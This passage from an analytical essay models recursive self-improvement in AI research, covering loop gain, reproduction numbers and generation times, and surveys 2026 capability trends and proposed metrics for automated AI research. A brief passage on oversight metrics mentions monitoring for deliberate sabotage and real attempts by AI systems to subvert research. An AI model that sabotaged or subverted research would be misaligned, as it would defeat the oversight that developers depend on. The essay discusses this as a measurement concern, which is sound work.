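These parameters are illustrations, not estimates. Burtsev picked the values of a to produce different kinds of behaviour and chose the 24-year baseline to match older expert surveys. That baseline now looks slow compared with the forecasts of late 2026.

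The weakly supercritical scenario is the most instructive because crossing the threshold barely affects when AGI arrives. R_AI is above 1 only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30, which takes about five years. If R_AI were capped at 1 during that period, AGI would arrive only about two months later. The other eleven years by which feedback brings AGI forward come from its effect along the whole path. Feedback keeps the speed of progress almost constant, whereas without it growing difficulty would cut that speed by three-quarters before AGI.

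The formula for σ in these simulations, 2/(1 − x), guarantees that each supercritical episode ends. σ doubles by the halfway point and grows without limit as capability x approaches 1, so R_AI must eventually fall to zero. In the Jones model, σ is constant and an episode need never end. Burtsev treats the limit as specific to one research paradigm and extendable by a discovery. In the weakly supercritical scenario, R_AI has fallen to 0.75 when AGI arrives. If a new architecture moved the limit from 1 to 1.5 at that moment, R_AI would jump to 1.5 and a second episode would begin.

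A shortage of chips can prevent companies from running a system they know how to build, without changing R_AI. Suppose that, when AGI arrives in the same scenario, the world has twice the computing power AGI needs, and that this supply grows by 28% a year. If ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, the wait between AGI and ASI lengthens from 11.8 to about 15.6 years.

### Laboratories that are supercritical only together

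AI laboratories hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and use much of the same software. Burtsev describes these connections with a matrix like the one for children and adults in an epidemic. Each entry is the effect of one laboratory's gains on a second laboratory's research, divided by the second laboratory's σ.

Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.2 from each of the other two. If all three get ahead by the same amount, each lead reproduces itself 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1 times. This is above the threshold of 1, so the group is supercritical. If they stopped sharing, each laboratory's reproduction number would fall to 0.7. An evaluator who examined the laboratories one at a time could find each one below the threshold and miss that the group is above it.

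Burtsev compared three illustrative networks. Closed laboratories that share little reach AGI after 10.4 years and ASI 6.1 years later. An open network with 20% less research effort reaches AGI after 9.8 years and ASI 2.8 years later. Rival blocs that share slowly and unevenly, but put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories, reach AGI first, after 9.0 years, and ASI 4.5 years later. In these simulations, more effort brings AGI forward and stronger sharing shortens the transition from AGI to ASI. The sizes of these effects again depend on the chosen parameters.

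The matrix may overstate the effect of sharing if laboratories keep making the same discoveries. A training trick doesn't help a laboratory that has already found it, just as a second exposure to measles has no effect on someone who already has the disease.

Connections between fields of research can have the same effect as connections between laboratories. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth reached a finite-time singularity within six years.

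### What a fixed generation time rules out

Models with singularities usually treat feedback as continuous, so every gain immediately starts producing further gains. Ord replaced this with separate trips round the loop, or generations, each taking some time T. The change matters most for the fastest kinds of growth. If capability A starts at 1 and rises continuously at a rate of A² per year, it reaches a singularity after one year, as before. If A instead rises by A² once per generation, and each generation takes a year, it grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million in five years. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period.

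A singularity therefore requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient:

- The generation times must shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite.
- The gains must add up to more than any finite amount.

Suppose successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on. Ten generations take 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a million take 14.4. The total grows without limit, so no singularity can occur, however large each gain is. Now suppose each generation takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's model. If the first takes half a year, infinitely many generations take exactly one year. Even if each generation adds only 1 to capability, capability passes every finite level before the year ends.

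Growth can still be very fast without a singularity, though. In one of Ord's examples without a singularity, the nth generation takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four generations, or about two years. In another example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This process has a singularity, but not for about 100 years, and after ten years A has risen by only about 10. The theorem classifies processes by what happens in the limit, and one without a singularity can outgrow one with a singularity over any period that people care about. Ord makes a related point about safety, which is that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year, with no change in the shape of the curve.

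*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) connects Ord's result to the returns to research. It adds a fixed delay to the Jones model, so that research labour depends on the efficiency of algorithms one delay earlier. If λ/β is above 1, efficiency never becomes infinite, but in the long run its exponent grows by a factor of λ/β per delay. With λ/β = 1.5 and a delay of six months, a total gain of 10² would grow to 10³ after six months and 10^4.5 after a year. The same limit on growth applies in Burtsev's model, where capability is a logarithm and a lead can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per delay. The proof does not cover a system with a second, instantaneous feedback.

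### Why the loop may have a minimum length

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains one reason. Parts of a training run have to wait for the results of earlier computations. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten this sequence. Faster chips would shorten it, but somebody has to develop them first. Trammell compares this to a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers joined, because they would need to design and test changes over several rounds.

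Crowding may also be worse than the Jones model allows. With a constant λ, each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell instead assumes that only so much research effort can be useful at one time, and that better tools for coordinating AI agents can raise this ceiling. The standard threshold still applies if the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, but if it rises more slowly, an explosion may take longer or turn into steady exponential growth, even if λ/β is above 1. Nobody has good estimates of how fast the ceiling rises.

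Growth can accelerate rapidly for a period even if generations have a minimum length. Suppose capability doubles with each generation, the first four generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and every later one also takes 1.5 months. The first four doublings take almost two years. Capability then doubles eight times a year, reaching about 8,000 times its starting level by the end of the third year. Ord expects a similar pattern: exponential growth at human speed, then acceleration as AI shortens the loop, then faster exponential growth that eventually levels off.

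### Neutrons in Fermi's reactor

Yudkowsky had already made a similar comparison, to a nuclear chain reaction, in 2013. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation, and the reaction sustains itself if the factor is above 1.

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago withdrew a neutron-absorbing rod in steps from a pile of uranium and graphite. After each of the early steps, the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off, as it should in a subcritical process with a steady outside source. After the final step, the multiplication factor was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons kept rising, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

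At that value, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so the average generation lasted a tenth of a second. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, take much less time than that, but about 0.6% are released later, when the fission fragments decay. Without these delayed neutrons, the multiplication factor would have been only 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, over a thousand times as fast, even though the overall multiplication factor would have been almost the same.

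AI research may also combine fast and slow feedback. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for better training methods and decades for new chip-making technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that a one-day loop returns 0.9 of each improvement and a six-month loop returns another 0.3. The total is 1.2, and a lead doubles about every four months. If the one-day loop returned 1.1 and the six-month loop 0.1, the total would be the same, but a lead would double in about a week. A laboratory's growth could therefore become much faster without any change in its total reproduction number. Ord doubts that the fastest loops can sustain growth alone, because they improve only a small part of the process and would soon run out of improvements.

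Yudkowsky says the reactor is an illustration, not an argument by analogy. Fermi knew the physics well enough to calculate in advance which layer of uranium would make the pile critical, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI research. Uranium also does not adapt to a control rod, whereas a company or an AI system that runs into a shortage will look for a way round it, which can change its multiplication factor.

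### What counts as one generation

Unlike measles infections, improvements in AI can't be counted and aren't much alike. One change may save 1% of training costs, while another makes a new kind of model possible. Burtsev avoids counting by measuring each gain as a percentage, so R_AI is a ratio of effects rather than the average number of further improvements each one leads to.

Improvements also have no single source. An infection normally comes from one other person, but a new training method may depend on a better coding agent, last month's experiments and an idea from another company, so any division of the credit is partly arbitrary. If a few discoveries account for most progress, as a few patients account for most measles cases, an estimate from a short period could also be misleading, because it would depend on whether the period happened to include one of those discoveries.

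It is also unclear when one generation ends. An experiment may take hours and an update to a coding tool may take a few days, while a new model takes months. Each can improve the research that follows. Ord compares the generation time to the average age of parents at the birth of their children, but accepts that some AI feedback loops won't have distinct generations of systems.

The choice of unit does not change which side of the threshold the system is on. If a lead grows fourfold in a year, it is multiplied by 4 per one-year generation, 2 per six-month generation or 1.12 per one-month generation, all of which are above 1. But leaving out a type of feedback can put the estimate on the wrong side. If improvements return 0.6 of their effect through new models and 0.5 through better tools, a researcher who studies only the models will find a subcritical process, when the true total is 1.1.

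Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Such reports would show whether the loop is getting shorter, but the time between models is only part of the generation time in Burtsev's model. An improvement keeps contributing to research after the next model arrives, until growing difficulty has eroded the lead it gave. If efficiency triples every year and σ is 0.4, this contribution lasts 2.3 years on average. Adding a six-month delay gives a mean generation time of 2.8 years, more than five times the delay.

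## What a growth curve can and cannot reveal about feedback

Most arguments about feedback in AI rely on the growth curve, because nobody can trace individual improvements to their sources. But the curve depends on both the loop gain and the growth of outside inputs, and many combinations of the two produce the same curve.

### The growth-rate amplifier

In the climate, feedback below the threshold multiplies a temperature change. In AI research, it multiplies a growth rate. Let u be the growth rate of research effort that comes from outside inputs, and let g be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Rising efficiency also makes AI more useful for research, which adds x × g to the growth of research effort. When progress is steady, efficiency grows ρ times as fast as research effort, so

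g = ρ × (u + x × g)

The product ρ × x is the loop gain, k. Moving the g terms to one side gives

g = ρ × u / (1 − k)

Without feedback, the growth rate would be ρ × u. Feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − k), which is about 1.4 at k = 0.28, 2.3 at k = 0.56 and 5 at k = 0.8. The first two values of k come from the rough calibration with twofold and fourfold productivity gains. If outside inputs alone would double efficiency every two years, feedback at these three values of k shortens the doubling time to 17, 11 and 5 months, respectively.

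The growth rate can take years to reach this level. Suppose outside inputs triple research effort every year, λ and β are both 0.6 (so ρ is 1), and k suddenly rises from 0 to 0.5. The growth rate eventually doubles, but extra improvements have to accumulate before they add much to research. After one year, efficiency is growing only 1.3 times as fast as it was before the rise, and after three years, 1.8 times as fast. A company's progress could therefore look almost normal for months after a large rise in k.

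A one-off gain, by contrast, speeds up growth only temporarily. Suppose a new coding tool raises research effort once, by enough to double the growth rate immediately, and AI adds nothing further. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so with the same exponents, growth is only 35% above its old rate after one year and 15% after two. To keep the growth rate doubled, AI would have to triple research effort again every year. Cotra makes the same point about Anthropic, where AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. One year of faster progress is therefore weak evidence about what happens next, because either a lasting rise in k or a single useful tool can produce it.

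### One growth rate, many loop gains

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Each row of the table fits this growth equally well. The last column again uses β = 0.6 and gives the growth rate one year after outside inputs stop growing.

| Loop gain, k | Amplifier | Yearly growth from outside inputs alone | Observed yearly growth | Yearly growth after a one-year freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
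| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 times | 3.0 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.28 | 1.4 | 2.2 times | 3.0 times | 2.1 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.6 times | 3.0 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 1.2 times | 3.0 times | 2.6 times |

Observed warming similarly fits either a sensitive climate with strong aerosol cooling or a less sensitive one with weak aerosol cooling. Roe and Armour showed that once warming and ocean heat uptake are known, uncertainty about forcing is equivalent to uncertainty about feedback. With their figures, 0.76°C of warming implies a sensitivity of 1.9°C if net forcing is one standard deviation above its central value, and 8.0°C if it is one standard deviation below.

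Climate scientists can try to measure aerosols separately. The equivalent for AI is to estimate how much progress outside inputs would have produced alone, which requires both their growth rate and ρ. Observing a change in outside inputs provides limited evidence about k. If their growth halves permanently, the growth of efficiency eventually halves too, whatever the value of k. The rows differ only in how quickly this happens, and the differences after one year are modest.

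The usual estimate of ρ can also count the feedback twice. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which should include the work of AI systems. If a researcher counts only staff and chips for experiments, the denominator is u, and the ratio is

g / u = ρ / (1 − k)

This ratio already contains the amplifier, so multiplying it by x, the rest of the loop, gives k/(1 − k) instead of k. A true loop gain of 0.5 then appears as 1, which is the threshold, and a true gain of 0.6 appears as 1.5. Dividing the estimate by 1 plus itself recovers k.

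Cunningham and colleagues include AI's work in their formula, but they had no figures for its share of research spending and assumed that total effort grew threefold a year. The resulting error is probably small in their estimate of 0.56 for k, because their figure for algorithmic progress dates from 2024, when AI contributed little to research. The error could be larger with the more recent estimate of tenfold progress, which raises k to 1.18. If the measured effort left out all of AI's contribution, the corrected k would be 0.54.

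### Inverting a growth rate

Epidemiologists can calculate the reproduction number, R, from an outbreak's growth rate and its generation time. Applying the same formula directly to AI capability gives a meaningless result. If efficiency tripled every year and a generation lasted six months, R would be 1.55 or 1.73, depending on how much generation times vary. The formula gives an R above 1 for anything that grows, but AI can improve without any feedback because old algorithms, unlike old infections, stay in use.

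The formula has to use the growth of the growth rate instead. In the Jones model, let r be the rate at which the growth rate of efficiency is itself rising. Ignoring delays,

k = 1 + (r − λ × u) / (β × g)

Suppose efficiency is currently tripling every year, its growth rate is rising by 40% a year, and λ and β are both 0.6. If outside inputs (staff and computing power) are constant, k is 1.5, which is above the threshold of 1, and the acceleration is self-sustaining. If those inputs grow by 75% a year, k is exactly 1, and if they triple every year, k is 0.5. The same curve can therefore fit either a runaway or a process well below the threshold, depending on how fast outside inputs have been growing.

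Outside inputs play the part of imported cases in an epidemic. When growth is steady, r is zero and the formula reduces to

k = 1 − (growth from outside inputs alone) / (observed growth)

Like the measles formula based on the imported share of cases, this one can't give a value above 1. But causes are harder to separate in AI research. A health official can ask a patient about recent travel, while a faster training method may come from a new employee, a larger budget for experiments and an AI coding agent all at once.

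The estimate of k also depends on the generation time. If improvements take six months to feed back into research, today's feedback comes from the slower progress of six months ago, so k must be larger to explain the same acceleration. With outside inputs doubling every year, k is 0.88 without a delay and 1.04 with a six-month delay. The wrong generation time can therefore put the estimate on the wrong side of 1, which cannot happen in an epidemic without imported cases.

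Even an accurate value of k today does not determine how far the acceleration will go. In Ord's example, a quantity grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continues, growth keeps accelerating but never reaches a finite-time singularity. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 15% and 30%, however, fit a singularity in the fourth month. The two sequences differ only in the second month, by less than the usual error in measures of AI progress. Ord concludes that local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, although an elasticity above 1 is still some evidence for an explosion.

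### Recovery from disturbances

A system near a threshold usually recovers slowly from disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down. Researchers can use this as a warning sign without knowing every cause of the system's growth. They can track how long disturbances last, or check whether successive measurements become more alike because each deviation persists into the next.

Suppose an AI laboratory falls slightly behind its expected path, perhaps because chips arrive late. It then has easier problems left to solve but weaker AI to help. Burtsev's model without delays implies that the gap closes at a rate of β × g × (1 − k). With efficiency tripling every year and β = 0.6, half the gap closes in 1.5 years at k = 0.28, 2.4 years at k = 0.56 and 5.3 years at k = 0.8, while at k = 1 the gap never closes.

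These times are far too long for a useful test. If researchers measured efficiency every quarter, the correlation between one deviation and the next would be 0.89 at k = 0.28 and 0.97 at k = 0.8. Distinguishing these values with reasonable confidence would take about 20 years of data, even with perfect measurements. The available measurements are also poor. A one-month interruption would leave a laboratory about 9% behind in algorithmic efficiency, while published estimates of a single year's progress range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold.

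A further problem is that critical slowing down may not occur. The half-lives above compare laboratories with the same growth rate, but when k rises in a single laboratory, its growth rate rises too. Substituting g = ρ × u / (1 − k) into the recovery rate gives

β × g × (1 − k) = λ × u

The half-life of a disturbance does not depend on the loop gain, k, which cancels out. Suppose outside inputs would triple efficiency every year at k = 0.56. If k rises from 0.28 to 0.8 with the same inputs, yearly growth eventually rises from about twofold to elevenfold, but the half-life stays at 2.4 years. At the higher k, the laboratory recovers a smaller fraction of the gap with each doubling of efficiency, but the doublings come correspondingly faster.

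Some slowing down remains if the loop has a delay. A six-month delay raises the half-life in this example from 2.5 to 3.8 years. Recovery also slows temporarily if k rises faster than the growth rate can follow. But anyone able to detect these changes would already have noticed the much larger change in growth.

### The choice of scale

The methods so far assume that researchers can measure a growth rate, but the rate depends on the units they choose. Ord illustrates the problem with chess programs. Their Elo ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of beating an opponent. Suppose a program gains 100 points every year and keeps playing the same opponent, which started at the same level.

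| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

The same progress is linear in Elo points, exponential in odds and slowing in average score. All three measures are correct and rank the program's yearly versions in the same order, but the size of each year's improvement depends on the measure.

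Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this problem affects every existing measure of AI capability. On a thermometer, one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. AI has no comparable unit, so one more percentage point on a test may represent a small improvement or a very large one. Test scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not whether progress is accelerating.

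Some measures can become infinite through ordinary, steady progress. Suppose a system makes 4 errors per 100 hours of work one year, then 3, 2, 1 and finally none in the following years. The average time between errors rises from 25 hours to 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite. That time grows faster than exponentially, although the error rate falls linearly. Ord points out that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time, somewhat resembles this measure. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or be slow to learn.

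Changing the capability scale does not affect the loop gain, because the change cancels out in the product of elasticities. The gain does depend on how researchers measure efficiency, including which result they hold fixed.

Whether "capabilities are accelerating" depends on the scale used to measure them. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, whether capability accelerates together with efficiency also depends on how the response of capability to efficiency changes as efficiency rises. On their exponential version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, that response has been nearly constant. If they used the index itself, constant growth in efficiency would add the same number of points every year, so the percentage growth in capability would fall.

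### Trends in 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, METR's time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. An earlier post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, put growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, progress became 2.1 times as fast. If feedback had been absent before and caused the whole speedup, the amplifier formula would give k = 0.52.

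This calculation assumes that outside inputs grew steadily and that the time horizon is a suitable scale. Both assumptions are doubtful. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 5% of a company's computing power and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share reaches 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. A fourth year of growth at that rate would require more computing power than the company has. A temporary change in how companies use their chips could therefore speed up progress for several years without feedback from AI. The November figure shows no slowdown yet, but the predicted period has another year to run.

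The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better scale for this purpose because it has risen by about 4.5 points for each doubling of the computing power used in training. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. If the relationship with computing power still holds, five points correspond to a little more than one doubling.

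The best score among AI companies can rise faster even if no company speeds up. Suppose one company starts 10 points ahead and gains 10 points a year, while another gains 20. The highest score rises by 10 points in the first year, then by 20 a year once the faster company takes the lead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth rose as Anthropic's share increased.

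METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is better evidence of faster progress within Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, one could read the company's public models alone as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the trend before or after it. Adding unreleased models weakens that reading and raises the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Comparing progress in two periods is fair only if researchers date the models from both in the same way. If a company releases each model six months after finishing it, switching from release dates to completion dates partway through the last year would make that year appear to contain 18 months of progress.

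Bot Mutiny reports that METR thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The public curve supports the claim that progress sped up but does not show why.

The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which mostly cover easily checked work in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, in which models have no external tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

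### What the companies report

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its overall progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

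If the feedback gain k is 0.5 and outside inputs grow steadily, feedback accounts for half of the growth rate, yet the growth rate stays constant. Feedback can therefore be a major cause of progress without causing acceleration, so steady growth in the index does not show that k is small. It is better evidence against a large rise in k several years ago, because such a rise would have had time to affect the growth rate. A recent rise could still be too new to detect, and slower growth in outside inputs could hide an older one.

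Kavukcuoglu's remark is weak evidence about the size of k, because "a major factor" could mean almost any share. The News International also links self-improvement to a faster launch schedule, but more frequent releases may each contain smaller improvements.

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that affect the estimate more directly. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent capability growth and that outsiders had usually overestimated the computing power used to train Claude models. Such errors can distort estimates of algorithmic progress.

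The Epoch index's rise of 14 points a year is equivalent to an 8.6-fold yearly increase in the computing power used for training. The table shows three ways to divide this increase between computing power and algorithms, assuming that research effort triples every year and using the fourfold productivity gain from the rough calibration.

| Yearly growth in training computing power | Implied growth in algorithmic efficiency | ρ | k |
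|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | 1.9 times | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 2 times | 4.3 times | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| None | 8.6 times | 1.96 | 1.11 |

The first row uses the middle of the four- to fivefold range of historical growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Kaplan's account supports a lower row if outsiders overestimated growth in computing power, but overestimating every model's computing power by the same factor would not change the growth rate or k. The lower rows may also involve double counting, because the index covers a period when AI was already helping with research. If the measured effort left out all of that help, the value of 1.11 would fall to 0.53.

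Rapid algorithmic progress can also come from outside the feedback loop. People may have found the improvements, and testing them required chips. Kaplan still describes computing power as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could therefore get most of its progress from better algorithms and still need growing outside inputs to find them.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra describes as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in November that it might "imminently" reach this point, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

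Speed is a reasonable basis for a safety rule, because very fast progress is dangerous whatever causes it. But a doubled growth rate requires a k of only 0.5 when growth is steady, so crossing Anthropic's threshold would not mean that progress had become self-sustaining. A company's progress could also be self-sustaining and stay below the threshold for years. If outside inputs were constant, k were 1.05 and efficiency were initially tripling every year, the growth rate would take about 15 years to double.

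## Measuring the AI feedback loop by parts and by experiment

Growing budgets can produce the same growth curve as feedback, so estimating the loop gain, k, requires evidence from inside AI laboratories. Researchers can measure each link of the loop separately, trace improvements back to their sources, or change one input and watch the effect.

### Measuring the links separately

Climate scientists estimate the feedbacks from clouds, water vapour and ice one at a time and add them. For AI, researchers would estimate the three factors of k and multiply them. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that laboratories could publish to make this possible.

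| Factor | What researchers have now | What laboratories could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, ρ | Outside estimates of algorithmic progress, total staff numbers, rough figures for computing power | Computing power used to train models since 2024, numbers of researchers and engineers, spending on each research input |
| Response of research effort to capability | Staff surveys and counts of code | Spending on running AI models for research, trials that give researchers better models |
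| Response of capability to efficiency | The rise in test scores with training computing power | Gains from better algorithms at several model sizes |

Spending figures affect the estimate of how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues average the growth rates of staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, weighting each by its share of spending. Suppose staff numbers double in a year while computing power of both kinds quadruples. If staff account for half of spending, research effort grows 2.8-fold. If they account for a fifth, it grows 3.5-fold. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ρ is 1.06 in the first case and 0.88 in the second.

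A laboratory that didn't want to reveal these shares could publish its total research spending, adjusted for changes in prices. It would have to build its own price index, because the price of computing falls quickly and wages don't.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what laboratories spend running AI models for research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compared the use of AI agents with the cost of human labour, which provides part of the missing figure. If agents cost half as much as staff, and staff account for 30% of research spending, agents account for 15%.

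Errors compound because the three factors are multiplied. Suppose each factor could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, k is uncertain by a factor of about 2, so a central estimate of 0.56 becomes a range from 0.28 to 1.1. If all three errors are in the same direction, k is wrong by a factor of 3.4.

The worst-measured link contributes most of the uncertainty in k, as clouds do for climate feedback. If the response of research effort is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the other two factors by 1.25 each, k is uncertain by a factor of 2.1. Perfect knowledge of the other two would only reduce this to 2. Data on how much improved models add to research would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than refining the other two estimates.

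Laboratories could also measure two of the links together by training one model with last year's methods and another with this year's, using the same computing power, and comparing their scores. Suppose the newer methods add 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each point raises research effort by 9%. Together, the 7 points raise research effort 1.83-fold. If research effort is tripling every year in total and growth is steady, k is ln 1.83 / ln 3, or 0.55. This calculation doesn't require measuring algorithmic efficiency, because it cancels out.

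The comparison should cover several model sizes. The transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less computing power than an older design in small training runs, but 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* as a warning about measures of efficiency.

### Fourteen metrics for automated research

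Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Nine of them could help to estimate k.

| Metric | What it could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Early sign of work that AI could take over | Tests leave out long, ambiguous projects |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | AI's effect on a given task | Expensive, and people's skills differ |
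| Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a fixed score | Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Does not identify the cause |
| Staff surveys | AI's effect on productivity | Subjective |
| AI's part in major decisions | Whether AI helps to choose research directions | Staff may understate it |
| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks AI has taken over | Time spent is not output |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Growth of human labour | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
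| Division of computing power between activities | Growth of experiments and AI labour | Companies may define the activities differently |
| Computing's share of research spending | Weight of computing relative to labour | Also rises with larger training runs |

The other five mainly concern human oversight. They cover tests of whether monitoring catches deliberate sabotage, evaluations of misaligned behaviour, defects in AI-generated work, real attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and lists of what AI may do without approval.

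Several of the nine metrics are easy to misread. Automation might eventually reduce the number of researchers, but Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable first, because AI makes people more productive at the work it can't do alone. A laboratory could therefore automate quickly and keep hiring. Combining metrics helps with some of these problems. If computing's share of spending rises, data on how computing power is divided would show whether the money paid for AI systems doing research or for larger training runs.

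Most of the figures would come from the companies. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and recommend outside checks and confidential reports to governments. Summaries can also leave out important uncertainty. According to Brinsa, only the private version of Anthropic's August report called a doubling of its research speed plausible.

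Publishing a metric also does not settle how to respond to it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the companies it examined had not proposed metric values at which they would limit automation.

### Tracing improvements to AI

Contact tracers try to record who infected whom. A laboratory could keep similar records for a new model by listing the changes that improved it and noting whether a person or an AI system proposed, wrote and tested each one. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a summary of such records, namely the share of technical advances that AI produced. Chan and colleagues suggest labelling AI-generated code, and asking staff after each major decision whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or the recommendation.

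These records would show what AI did, but not how much progress a laboratory would have made without it. AI's contribution is the difference between that progress, which nobody observes, and the progress the laboratory actually made. Suppose an AI agent finds a change that cuts training costs by 20%. The records would be the same whether researchers would have found the change a month later or missed it for years. In the first case the agent saved them a month, while in the second nearly the whole gain is due to the agent.

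People also work differently when AI is available. Some researchers would have searched for cheaper training methods themselves if they hadn't had the agent. Because they had it, they may have worked on better training data instead, which also improved the model but was recorded as their work alone.

Gains are also hard to divide between researchers and AI systems that work together. If a researcher has an idea and an AI system makes it work, removing either one loses the whole gain. If each were credited with the gain lost by removing it, the total would be 200%, so any division of the credit is a convention.

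A laboratory could partly estimate AI's contribution to its progress by removing the changes that AI proposed and retraining. Suppose a year's changes reduce the computing power needed for a given score from 100 units to 60, and the laboratory needs 75 units without AI's changes. On a logarithmic scale, AI's proposals account for 44% of the reduction. This estimate is too high if people would have found some of the same changes, and too low if AI also helped with the changes that people proposed.

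METR faced the same problem when it judged that AI had caused about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration. Other causes, such as changes in staff or research strategy, remain possible, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR called its own figure substantially uncertain.

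AI's share of improvements, even if measured accurately, is not the loop gain. Suppose AI produces half of all improvements at two laboratories. At one, each new model produces twice as many as its predecessor for the same money, while at the other it produces the same number. AI's share is the same at both today, but better AI speeds up research only at the first. Tracers would therefore have to record which model produced each improvement and how much that model cost to run.

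### Trials with software developers

In a randomised trial, chance decides when people can use AI, so researchers don't have to guess what those people would have done without it. The best-known example is the trial that METR researchers ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

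The experiment involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Because the developers defined the tasks in advance, AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

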